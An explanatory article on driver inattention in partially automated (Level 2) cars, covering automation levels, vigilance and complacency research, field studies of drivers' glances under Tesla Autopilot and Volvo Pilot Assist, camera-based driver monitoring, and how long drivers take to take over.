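# Driver inattention in partially automated cars and how gaze monitoring detects it

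## What is the driver still responsible for when the car steers itself?

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches, but it still needs a driver to watch the road and step in when the automation fails. Ford sells such a system as BlueCruise and General Motors as Super Cruise, and most large carmakers have something similar. People tend to watch the road less as the car does more of the driving. Carmakers have therefore begun to fit driver monitoring systems (DMS), which are sensors and software that judge whether the driver is attentive, awake and available. Many recent ones rely on a small camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes.

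The driver must still watch the road and brake for hazards that the automation ignores. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control on a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which adjusts speed to the traffic, ignores any vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. If the car is travelling at 75 mph (about 120 km/h) on a motorway at night and comes up behind a car already stopped in its lane, the cruise control will not slow down. Ford told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that it designed the system this way because the sensors can more easily mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stationary vehicle at long range, and braking sharply for a bridge would endanger the traffic behind (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, NTSB, 2026).

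Automatic emergency braking is a separate function. On the Mach-E, it can brake for a stationary vehicle, but only when radar and camera together give high confidence that the object is a hazard. Ford told the investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence at high speed in the dark. Two Mach-Es struck stopped vehicles in such conditions in early 2024, and three people died.

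The dashboard may not change as the gap closes. The lane markings are clear, the speed is steady, and there is no fault to report. This is a silent failure, in which the automation misses a hazard, or can no longer handle the situation, without alerting the driver. Ford's manual warns owners that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it omits the 65 mph threshold.

### Levels of automation

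SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced the usual six-level classification of driving automation in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, places the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, you are driving even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, whereas from Level 3 upwards you are not driving while the feature is on, even if you are in the driver's seat.

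| Level | What the car does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises constantly |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and intervenes as needed |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives within set limits | May look away, but must drive when asked |
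| 4 | Drives within set limits | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Need not take over |

At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver must still notice what is happening, decide how to respond, and take over if the automation stops working. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets rules for approving Level 2 cars, treats these systems as assistance that never replaces the driver, so no responsibility passes to the car. Collision warnings don't change this division either. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes them from its levels because they neither automate the driving task nor change the driver's role in it.

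A car's level of automation also has little to do with how impressive the car seems. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, points out that a new Mercedes system can drive through a city from one address to another but is still Level 2, because the driver has to pay attention, keep hands on the wheel and take over when necessary. Hands-free driving does not raise the level either, though it removes one of the signs that somebody is still in charge.

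At Level 3, the car has to notice a stopped vehicle ahead. In a summary chart from SAE (2022), the human's duty is "When the feature requests, you must drive". UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It requires the system to perform the whole driving task, including stopping behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. When the system reaches its limits, perhaps at a motorway exit or where the lane markings have gone, it issues a takeover request and suspends whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as coming to a stop. The Level 3 driver also has to stay available as a backup, but for failures that the car announces.

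Few people can buy a car with a Level 3 system yet. Volkswagen introduced its first in 2026 on two models for China (Carscoops, *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*, 2026). General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026).

Level 2, by contrast, is common. The NTSB estimates that more than half of new vehicles from the major carmakers have it, based on PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), for which nine carmakers pooled their equipment records with the US road safety regulator. Lane centring, which continuously steers the car along the middle of its lane, was in 54% of their 2023 model-year vehicles, up from 0.8% for 2015. The NTSB reasons that cars with lane centring also have adaptive cruise control and can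 therefore run at Level 2. PARTS applies the Level 2 label only to systems that combine the two functions, which it found in 33.8% of vehicles. A third is the safer figure for complete Level 2 systems, and a half for cars with the components. Both figures exclude Tesla, which was not among the nine carmakers, and vehicles built after July 2023. They also count every car that has the equipment, whether or not its driver uses it.

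### What it means to be aware of a stopped car

Psychologists and engineers use the term "situational awareness" for the driver's grasp of all this. Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer, gave the standard account in 1995, dividing it into perception of what is around, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next.

On the motorway, perception means noticing something ahead, such as a pair of red lights or a dark shape between the lane markings. This alone is not much use, because most red lights on a motorway belong to cars moving at about the same speed. Comprehension means understanding that this vehicle is standing still in the driver's own lane and that the automation has not begun to slow down for it. Projection means recognising that at this speed the gap is shrinking by about 33 metres every second, that a collision is a few seconds away, and whether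 the lane to the right will be free by then.

Comprehension can lag behind perception because a distant car's apparent size changes little during a brief glance. To a driver approaching at 75 mph, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide spans about 0.7 of a degree of the view from 150 metres away and about 0.9 of a degree a second later. A driver who looks up briefly at that distance can see the car clearly but have little evidence that it has stopped. Even a driver who understands that it has stopped may misjudge what will happen next by assuming that the automation will brake. This mistake is a form of overreliance, which means depending on the automation more than its abilities justify.

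### Kinds of inattention

Inattention means paying too little attention to what safe driving requires at that moment, whatever the cause. Distraction is inattention that occurs because something else draws the driver's attention away, and researchers usually divide it into visual, manual and cognitive types. Visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, as when a driver reads a map on the centre screen. Manual distraction occupies the hands, as when a driver unwraps a sandwich or holds a phone. Cognitive distraction takes the driver's thoughts off driving, which a difficult phone conversation can do even while the eyes stay on the road and both hands stay on the wheel. Typing a message involves all three.

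Mind-wandering is harder to identify because there is no competing task. The driver's thoughts drift, usually unintentionally. The NTSB attributes this mostly to a lack of anything that demands attention, and contrasts it with deliberate misuse such as watching a video. Little demands the driver's attention on a motorway when the car is steering, although boredom is not the only reason vigilance declines. Drowsiness, by contrast, is a decline in wakefulness, and a drowsy driver may try hard to pay attention and still fail. Alcohol and drugs can have much the same effect through different mechanisms.

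The differences between kinds of inattention matter because each produces different signs. Visual distraction shows in where the driver looks. Drowsiness shows in the eyelids and, during ordinary driving, in the steering. Ford's drowsiness detector on the Mach-E looks for variations in steering, so it can work only when the driver, rather than the automation, is steering. Cognitive distraction and mind-wandering produce the faintest signs.

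### Eyes, glances and fixations

The eyes jump from point to point across a scene and hold nearly still between jumps, typically for a few tenths of a second. These pauses are called fixations, and the visual system takes in almost all fine detail during them. A glance is a larger unit, a continuous period in which the eyes stay within one area, such as the road or the centre screen. A glance of a second and a half at a navigation map might contain four or five fixations, on details such as a street name or an arrow. At 75 mph, the car travels about 50 metres in that time.

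Sharp vision covers only a small patch at the centre of gaze, about two degrees across, or roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. A driver needs this central vision to read a sign or to tell a parked lorry from a moving one. Peripheral vision takes in the rest of the scene in much less detail. It is fairly good at picking up movement and tracking lane edges, which is why people can stay in lane for a moment while they look at the radio. It is worse at detecting that a distant car directly ahead is getting closer. A record of where a driver looked is therefore not a reliable record of what they noticed. The driver may have noticed something off to one side without looking at it, or looked straight at something and failed to take it in.

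### Why the car needs evidence about the driver

At Level 2, the driver must watch the road because the automation can fail without warning. It cannot request a takeover for a hazard that its sensors have missed or that its software has dismissed as a road sign. Unless the car measures the driver's state, the automation runs the same way whether the driver is alert or asleep. A car that relies on the driver as a backup should therefore check that the driver is paying attention.

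With some evidence of what the driver has and has not perceived, the car can sound a warning, slow down, or refuse to go on. If the driver's eyes have been on the centre screen for the past three seconds, that is fairly strong evidence that the driver has not examined the road ahead. Eyes on the road are much weaker evidence that the driver has seen a stopped car ahead.

UNECE leaves responsibility with the driver but still requires driver monitoring, because it reasons that the better a system works, the more a driver will trust it and the less closely he or she will supervise it. Holding drivers legally to the duty they accepted does not make them able to perform it, and the people in the stopped car never agreed to the arrangement.

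Better sensors would help a good deal in this example. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to activate for a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph, day or night, though it must prevent the collision entirely only up to 62 mph. But a Level 2 system by definition leaves some events to the driver. If those events become rarer, the driver gets less practice in handling them and has less reason to expect them, so better sensors weaken the case for monitoring less than one might hope. The SAE levels do not settle whether cars should monitor drivers, because they are definitions rather than a safety standard, and a car can count as Level 2 with no driver monitoring.

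### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

Carmakers have two main ways of checking whether a driver is paying attention. One is to detect hands on the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures the small twisting force that a driver's hands apply, and some cars use electrical sensors in the rim that respond to touch. In the Mach-E's hands-on mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without any measurable force. The equipment is cheap, but a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, because the driver may be looking at a phone. Some drivers have also attached weights to the wheel to imitate a hand. The NTSB has pressed carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method, and hands-free systems need a different one in any case.

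The other way is to point a camera at the driver's face and estimate where the driver is looking. Toyota introduced this in 2006 on the Lexus GS 450h. A camera on the steering column tracked the face using infrared light. If the driver was not attending to the road and the car detected danger ahead, it flashed a light, sounded a warning and then braked briefly. In 2008, a version on the Toyota Crown also tracked the eyelids to detect drowsiness. These systems were meant to assist people who were driving manually.

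Cadillac used the camera for a different purpose in 2017, when it launched Super Cruise on the CT6. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on specially mapped highways while the camera checked that they kept watching the road. BMW followed in 2019 with hands-free driving in slow traffic, and Ford in 2021 with the Mach-E, whose camera sits on top of the steering column and tracks both head position and gaze.

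A camera monitors the driver more directly than a check for hands on the wheel because it shows where the driver is looking. However, looking at the road doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention to it. UNECE accepts hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both as signs that a driver is engaged, but acknowledges that current monitoring detects physical disengagement and cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

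## How does attention change when the car does the driving?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to pay less attention to it over time. Engineers saw this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits long before it appeared in cars, and most of the explanations researchers now apply to drivers come from those settings.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic argument about process plant control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be hard and to come up when something has already gone wrong. The operators must also check that the automatic system is working properly, even though the designer installed it because it does the job better than they do.

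Lane centring and adaptive cruise control take over the easy part of motorway driving, which is holding a lane and a distance in steady traffic. The driver still has to handle harder tasks, such as recognising a stationary vehicle in the dark. Steering by hand helps the driver stay aware of traffic, because it requires a look at the road every second or two to keep the car from drifting, and the driver sees the traffic with each look. Once the car holds the lane by itself, the driver's only remaining reason to look is to check on the car, and those checks rarely reveal a problem.

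Bainbridge also noticed that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until correction is no longer possible. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than silently. Operators watching a steady process were often made to log the readings to keep them attentive, but she was sceptical of this because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A check for hands on the steering wheel has much the same weakness, since a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

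In her paper, she argues from experience with plants and reports no experiment of her own. A plant operator may also have minutes to find out what is wrong, while a driver has seconds. Two lines of laboratory work support her argument with measurements, one on people trying to watch and the other on people with other things to do.

### Why watching gets harder during a drive

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with volunteers who watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

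Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether this happens to the driver of an automated car. Participants sat in a simulator while the car drove itself, and watched the vehicles waiting at junctions. They had to tell vehicles that had stopped safely from those that intruded into the driver's lane, a hazard that the automation did not detect, according to KTTZ, a public radio station in Texas. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that the number of hazards they caught fell by 30% between the start and the end of the drive, and that their reactions tended to slow.

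Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports that in a follow-up experiment, the response to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes. Greenlee told KTTZ that the task's high demands on attention caused the decline, whereas the everyday explanation is boredom. If Greenlee is right, watching for a rare hazard is tiring even though it looks like idleness, and a driver can get worse at it while trying hard. Shorter spells of watching would then help more than reminders to concentrate. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee says that drivers must stay alert until automation can handle every situation, and that they are not doing so.

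It is hard to say how far the 30% fall would carry over to a real motorway. The participants knew that hazards would come, knew what they looked like and had nothing else to do, which should make detection easier than in ordinary driving. But the participants also had to make repeated fine judgements at the junctions, which motorway driving seldom requires. Either way, a 30% fall is much less severe than Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" suggests.

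### Complacency and the lesson of uneventful hours

Automation researchers use "complacency" to mean checking the automation too rarely because it seems to be working well. Unlike in the vigilance decrement, the operator is still able to pay attention but is directing it elsewhere.

The first experimental evidence came from a simulated cockpit. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants manually steered and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. In one condition, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either low or high. In the other, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20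 minutes, people working with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than those working with the alternating one.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the routine's misses very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competition for attention. Participants with other tasks took time for them from the one the routine seemed to be handling. A driver with a phone within reach is in a similar position, except that the competing task is optional.

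Greenlee's participants also had a single task, but they got worse at it. Malfunctions on a computer display may have been easier to recognise than a badly stopped car, which would fit Greenlee's view that the demands of the task matter. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Drivers easily learn complacency because the automation rarely fails while they are looking away. Suppose a commuter drives with the automation on for 220 hours a year, and once a year it misses something she has to deal with. She habitually looks at her phone for five seconds at a time, 20 times an hour, which is 100 seconds an hour, or one thirty-sixth of her driving. If the failures are random, one will coincide with a look at the phone about once in 36 years. In her first year she looks away 4,400 times, probably without incident, so her own experience leads her to conclude that looking away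 is safe. Yet if a million drivers share her habit, about 28,000 failures a year will happen while a driver is looking at a phone.

If engineers made the automation ten times more reliable, the commuter could look at her phone ten times as much, for more than a quarter of the drive, and the automation would still fail while she was looking at her phone only once in 36 years. Overreliance can therefore grow with each improvement to the car, without the driver ever making a decision that feels reckless. Drivers learn the danger sooner when they steer the car themselves. A driver who looks down for five seconds on a motorway will often look up to find the car drifting towards the next lane, and will remember it.

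The example is much simpler than real driving, where failures cluster in places such as roadworks and drivers look up when traffic gets heavier. Finding out whether they look up enough requires studies of actual driving.

### Glances on real roads

Most of the evidence comes from naturalistic studies, which use in-car cameras to record people's everyday driving. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week along a busy American interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, as much as they felt comfortable with, and coded every glance by hand from the video. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel.

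Those averages look unremarkable, but they don't show the change in the extremes. With Autopilot on, drivers' single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away over a cluster of glances. A driver who looks away from the road for 26% of a minute, or about 15 seconds, may do it in thirty glances of half a second or in three of five seconds.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 episodes in which a Tesla driver turned Autopilot off on a highway for no urgent reason. Drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving before they turned it off than after. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were down towards the lap or across to the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. The figure in manual driving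 was 4%, according to Cars.com's *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. With Autopilot on, drivers made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, such as checking the mirrors. They also didn't make up for their long glances away with longer glances at the road ahead.

Failing to check the mirrors may matter as much as using a phone. A driver who has to swerve round a stopped car needs to know what is in the next lane, and a camera that checks only for eyes on the road ahead would not detect that the driver has stopped using the mirrors.

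In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to test whether attention fades the longer Autopilot stays on. They found no gradual decline. Immediately after the owners switched the system on, glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Both then stayed at about that level until the owner was getting ready to switch off. A vigilance decrement would take tens of minutes to appear, so it cannot explain an immediate drop in attention. The owners had presumably decided some time before what Autopilot would let them do.

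One study's findings are less alarming. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) recorded 16 Tesla owners over three days and found that their off-road glances were somewhat similar to those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, though far more variable. Glances did not differ between owners who mostly kept their hands on the wheel and those who mostly did not, which is evidence against using hands on the wheel to judge whether drivers are watching the road.

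Drivers who look away from the road may still be supervising the car. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car and gave them no other task. The participants concentrated on the road while driving manually. With the automation on, they were in a sense supervising when they looked for long periods at a tablet that displayed the speed limit, upcoming hazards and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Some of the 13% of glance time that Gaspar and Carney's drivers gave to the instrument panel was probably similar, since the panel shows whether the automation is still on. But a display can only show what the car has detected, so a driver who watches it instead of the road will miss the hazards that the sensors miss.

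Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. That gap is much larger than any in the Tesla studies. The automated car handled the whole driving task, so the figures better illustrate where attention goes when people think they can leave the driving to the car than how much it shifts at Level 2.

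### A month with Pilot Assist

If drivers learn to rely too much on automation during uneventful hours, their overreliance should grow with use. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers in Massachusetts a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less. This would be expected if having to steer keeps people looking at the road.

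The first figures published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, contained video-coding errors. According to the correction, which now heads IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. But in a later analysis that includes the same ten people, 17 is the ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. The odds of drivers taking both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist rose about 9.5 times from the first two weeks to the last two, though this remained uncommon, going from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%.

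The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), adds two more groups of drivers in the same two cars, for 29 people in all. It covers only motorway-type roads and speeds above 25 mph. Analysts watched the video for visual-manual activities, which take the eyes and a hand, such as holding a phone, using the centre screen, eating or grooming. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent on them.

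| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

In the first fortnight, drivers in Groups A and B engaged less in other activities with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, and in the second fortnight they engaged more. They seem to have been cautious until they found that the system works, and then relaxed. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other activities throughout.

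The last column shows how limited some of this evidence is. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, so it represents about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities among ten people. One or two long episodes could account for much of it. Group A's increase in visual-manual activity was not statistically significant, although its increase in hands-free driving was. Group C's figures come from far more driving. In the first fortnight, the odds of a visual-manual activity were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as with manual driving, a significant difference. In the second fortnight, the difference was not significant.

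Group C may have been distracted from the start because several things had changed before its drivers took part. Volvo dealers had updated the software twice during routine maintenance. After the first update, lane centring stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as curves, tunnels and exits without lane markings. The second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers had also changed the training. Groups A and B heard mostly about where the system works and what its limits are, whereas group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Finally, the researchers had changed the recruitment rule from a daily motorway commute of at least 30 minutes each way to at least 100 miles of motorway commuting a week.

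The first update is unlikely to be the cause by itself, because group B also received it and behaved much like group A. Louder warnings would hardly encourage people to pick up a phone. The training is harder to rule out, since telling people what a system does well could easily make them trust it. But the groups differed most in how much they drove. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the journal article on the trial, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that group C's extensive driving on roads where the system performs well may have contributed to the immediate increase in distraction.

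The hours in the table support this reading, and they also suggest that "immediate" may be inaccurate. In the first two weeks, the average driver in group C contributed two hours of Pilot Assist driving to the analysis, while the average driver in groups A and B contributed less than 20 minutes in the whole month. Drivers learn from hours with the system on, which the number of days in the trial measures poorly. Group C may have gone through the same change as the others within its first few days, too quickly to show up in a comparison of two-week periods. However, the software, training, recruitment and mileage all changed together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

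Drivers new to Autopilot also changed their behavior over a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 of them. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they answered the car's alerts faster but spent a growing share of the time around those alerts disengaged from driving.

### Studies that found little or no decline

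The largest of these field studies, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, found no such effect. Rau, Russell and colleagues lent cars of five makes to 120 people around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both automated steering and speed control on. The researchers compared about 3,400 15-second clips from the recordings, in which both functions were on, one was on, or both were available but off. Tasks unrelated to driving were equally common in all three conditions, and drivers looked away from the road for a similar amount of time.

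One reason may be how non-driving tasks were counted. The most common were talking to a passenger and monitoring the instrument panel, and 15 seconds is long enough for most clips to include a task like these. This would make a difference in task counts harder to detect, but it does not explain why eyes-off-road times were also similar. The cars may be another reason. They dated from 2015 to 2017 and all required frequent intervention, so drivers had no chance to learn that watching was unnecessary. In some cars, the steering assistance acted only as the car approached a lane marking. Drivers' trust in the speed control grew over the four weeks, while their trust in the steering hardly changed.

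Trust may also explain why the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, found opposite results in two sets of recordings. In the first, drivers had 50% higher odds of doing a secondary task, and 80% higher odds of doing a visual or manual one, when they used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance together than when they drove without them. In the second, drivers were more distracted when driving manually. The Foundation thinks these drivers may not have trusted the systems.

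*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a paper from MIT, is more reassuring about Autopilot itself. It examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, marked 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and judged whether the driver had anticipated or responded in good time. It concluded that drivers in the sample maintained "functional vigilance", or enough attention to step in when needed. Studies that only count glances can miss this, because a driver can look away often and still look back at the right moments. But the sample consists of disengagements, so it would leave out any episode in which a driver never noticed a hazard, left Autopilot on and came to no harm.

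Reagan and colleagues mention another result that points away from complacency. McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on the road before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. After the six weeks, drivers had a higher mental workload with the automation on than when driving manually, which suggests that some people keep working at supervising the car.

The Delft study *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) analysed ten Dutch drivers, three in Teslas and seven in BMWs, who drove for a month without automation and then for up to about two months with it available. The team could not track the drivers' eyes reliably, so it tried to work out what each driver was looking at from the angle of the head. The software was right only 69% of the time overall, which the researchers judged too poor to use.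 They instead measured how much the head moved, and found no difference between Level 2 driving and the manual month, and no consistent change as drivers gained experience. A driver can read a phone held low with a small dip of the eyes, so unchanged head movement is weak evidence about glances. The manual month is more valuable, because it helps address a weakness in nearly all the other studies.

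### Do drivers simply switch it on when the road is easy?

Drivers choose when to use the automation, and they prefer it on quiet, straight roads. Rau and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to activate the systems in heavy traffic, in rain and away from interstates, and Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* found most Level 2 use on motorways. Drivers would look away more on quiet, straight roads in any case, so some of the extra distraction is due to the road rather than the automation.

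The driving situation can affect where drivers look as much as automation does. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, tracked the eyes of 17 drivers over ten months. According to Stapel and colleagues' summary, automation lowered the share of time drivers looked at the centre of the road by about 3%, while following another vehicle raised it by about 4%. A comparison that ignored how often there was a car in front could therefore badly misjudge automation's effect.

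The Delft drivers show this bias. Once they could choose between manual driving and Level 2, they moved their heads more when driving manually than they had in the month when they only drove manually. The left-to-right spread rose from 13.5 to 15.7 degrees in the Teslas and from 9.5 to 10.2 in the BMWs, presumably because they were choosing to drive manually on demanding stretches, such as those with many lane changes. Level 2 seems to make people look around less when compared with this later manual driving, but it makes no difference when compared with the manual-only month. Most field studies only have data on manual driving from periods when drivers could also use Level 2.

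Reagan and colleagues restricted the comparison to one type of road, which removes differences between road types but not other differences in driving conditions. It is better to compare driving with the system on against driving with it available but off, as Rau and colleagues did. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* applied the same control to 19 drivers in Virginia and found that they looked away from the road for longer with the automation active. But these drivers came from the same recording project as the AAA Foundation's first group, so the two results are not independent. *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* (2024) makes the comparison more precise by matching moments with Level 2 on and off for circumstances such as the time of day, and by separating junctions from open road.

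The Tesla studies, which look at drivers switching Autopilot on and off, control for more than these do, because the driver, the weather and usually the road are the same a few seconds before and after. Their weakness is that people turn Autopilot off when, for example, an exit is coming up, and they would pay more attention then anyway. The growth that Reagan and colleagues saw in groups A and B avoids this problem because it compares earlier and later driving with Pilot Assist on. Easy roads could explain it only if the drivers had moved to easier roads halfway through the month. However, this result is based on the fewest minutes of driving.

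None of these designs accounts for why drivers switch the automation on. A driver may do so because he already wants to write a message, in which case the distraction is the reason he uses the automation. If drivers were only moving their distractions from manual to assisted driving, possibly to everyone's benefit, they should become more attentive when driving manually. In the Volvo trial they mostly did not. Visual-manual activity during manual driving rose over the month in groups A and C, and fell only in group B, by too little to rule out chance.

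## How long does a driver take to recover awareness and take over?

Drivers look away from the road more when the car is steering, so some will be looking away when they have to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In experiments with urgent takeovers, drivers typically take two or three seconds. They need longer, often more than seven seconds, to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, so they may start steering before they know what is beside the car.

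### The steps of a takeover

A takeover begins when the driver notices a need to act, either because the car sounds a tone or because a hazard comes into view. The driver looks up from the phone to the road while moving their hands to the wheel and a foot to a pedal. The driver then has to work out which lanes are free and how fast everyone is moving, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and do it. These steps overlap, and the driver can be reaching for the wheel while still searching the road.

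Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!*, timed the steps in a BMW driving simulator in 2013. Their drivers were busy with a visual search task on a screen when the request came. They looked up after about half a second, had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds and first checked a mirror after about three, according to the summary that Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) give in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*

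Drivers get their hands on the steering wheel early because reaching for it is a practised movement that requires no knowledge of the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input. Gold and colleagues defined this as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way; smaller movements only steady the car.

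Gold and Bengler warn in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* that a driver who deliberately steers or brakes has not necessarily assessed the situation correctly. They recommend also measuring the quality of the takeover, for example by how violently the car swerves and whether the driver checked the mirrors.

### Urgent requests

In Gold and colleagues' main experiment, 32 BMW employees sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them the system was flawless and they did not have to watch the road. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and at the same moment the car requested a takeover. Half the participants had five seconds before reaching the crash, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

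With five seconds to take over, drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. Drivers therefore spent about half of the extra two seconds deciding what to do and the rest on the manoeuvre.

The takeovers were rough. In the five-second condition, peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² after automated driving, close to the limit of a car's grip on a dry road, compared with 2.9 m/s² in manual driving. Some drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both automated groups, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, so nobody hit anything there, but they point out that a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision.

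Manual drivers given five seconds reacted after about 1.2 seconds, leaving them slightly less time to act than the automated drivers given seven. Yet the automated drivers manoeuvred about twice as hard. The two extra seconds did not make up for what the manual drivers already knew about the road. However, this comparison includes only a handful of manual drivers, and the difference in harshness between the two automated groups was not statistically significant.

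### Requests with time to spare

Many takeovers need not be urgent, because a motorway exit is predictable well in advance. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested non-urgent takeovers with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper while the car drove at 70 mph, and took over when prompted. This took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

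The longest times are a poor measure of how fast those drivers could have responded. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so nobody had been away from driving for long. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), a companion paper on simulator and road driving, reports that participants were told to take over only when they felt it was safe. A driver who finishes reading a paragraph and checks the mirrors first may take ten seconds but take over better than one who grabs the wheel after two.

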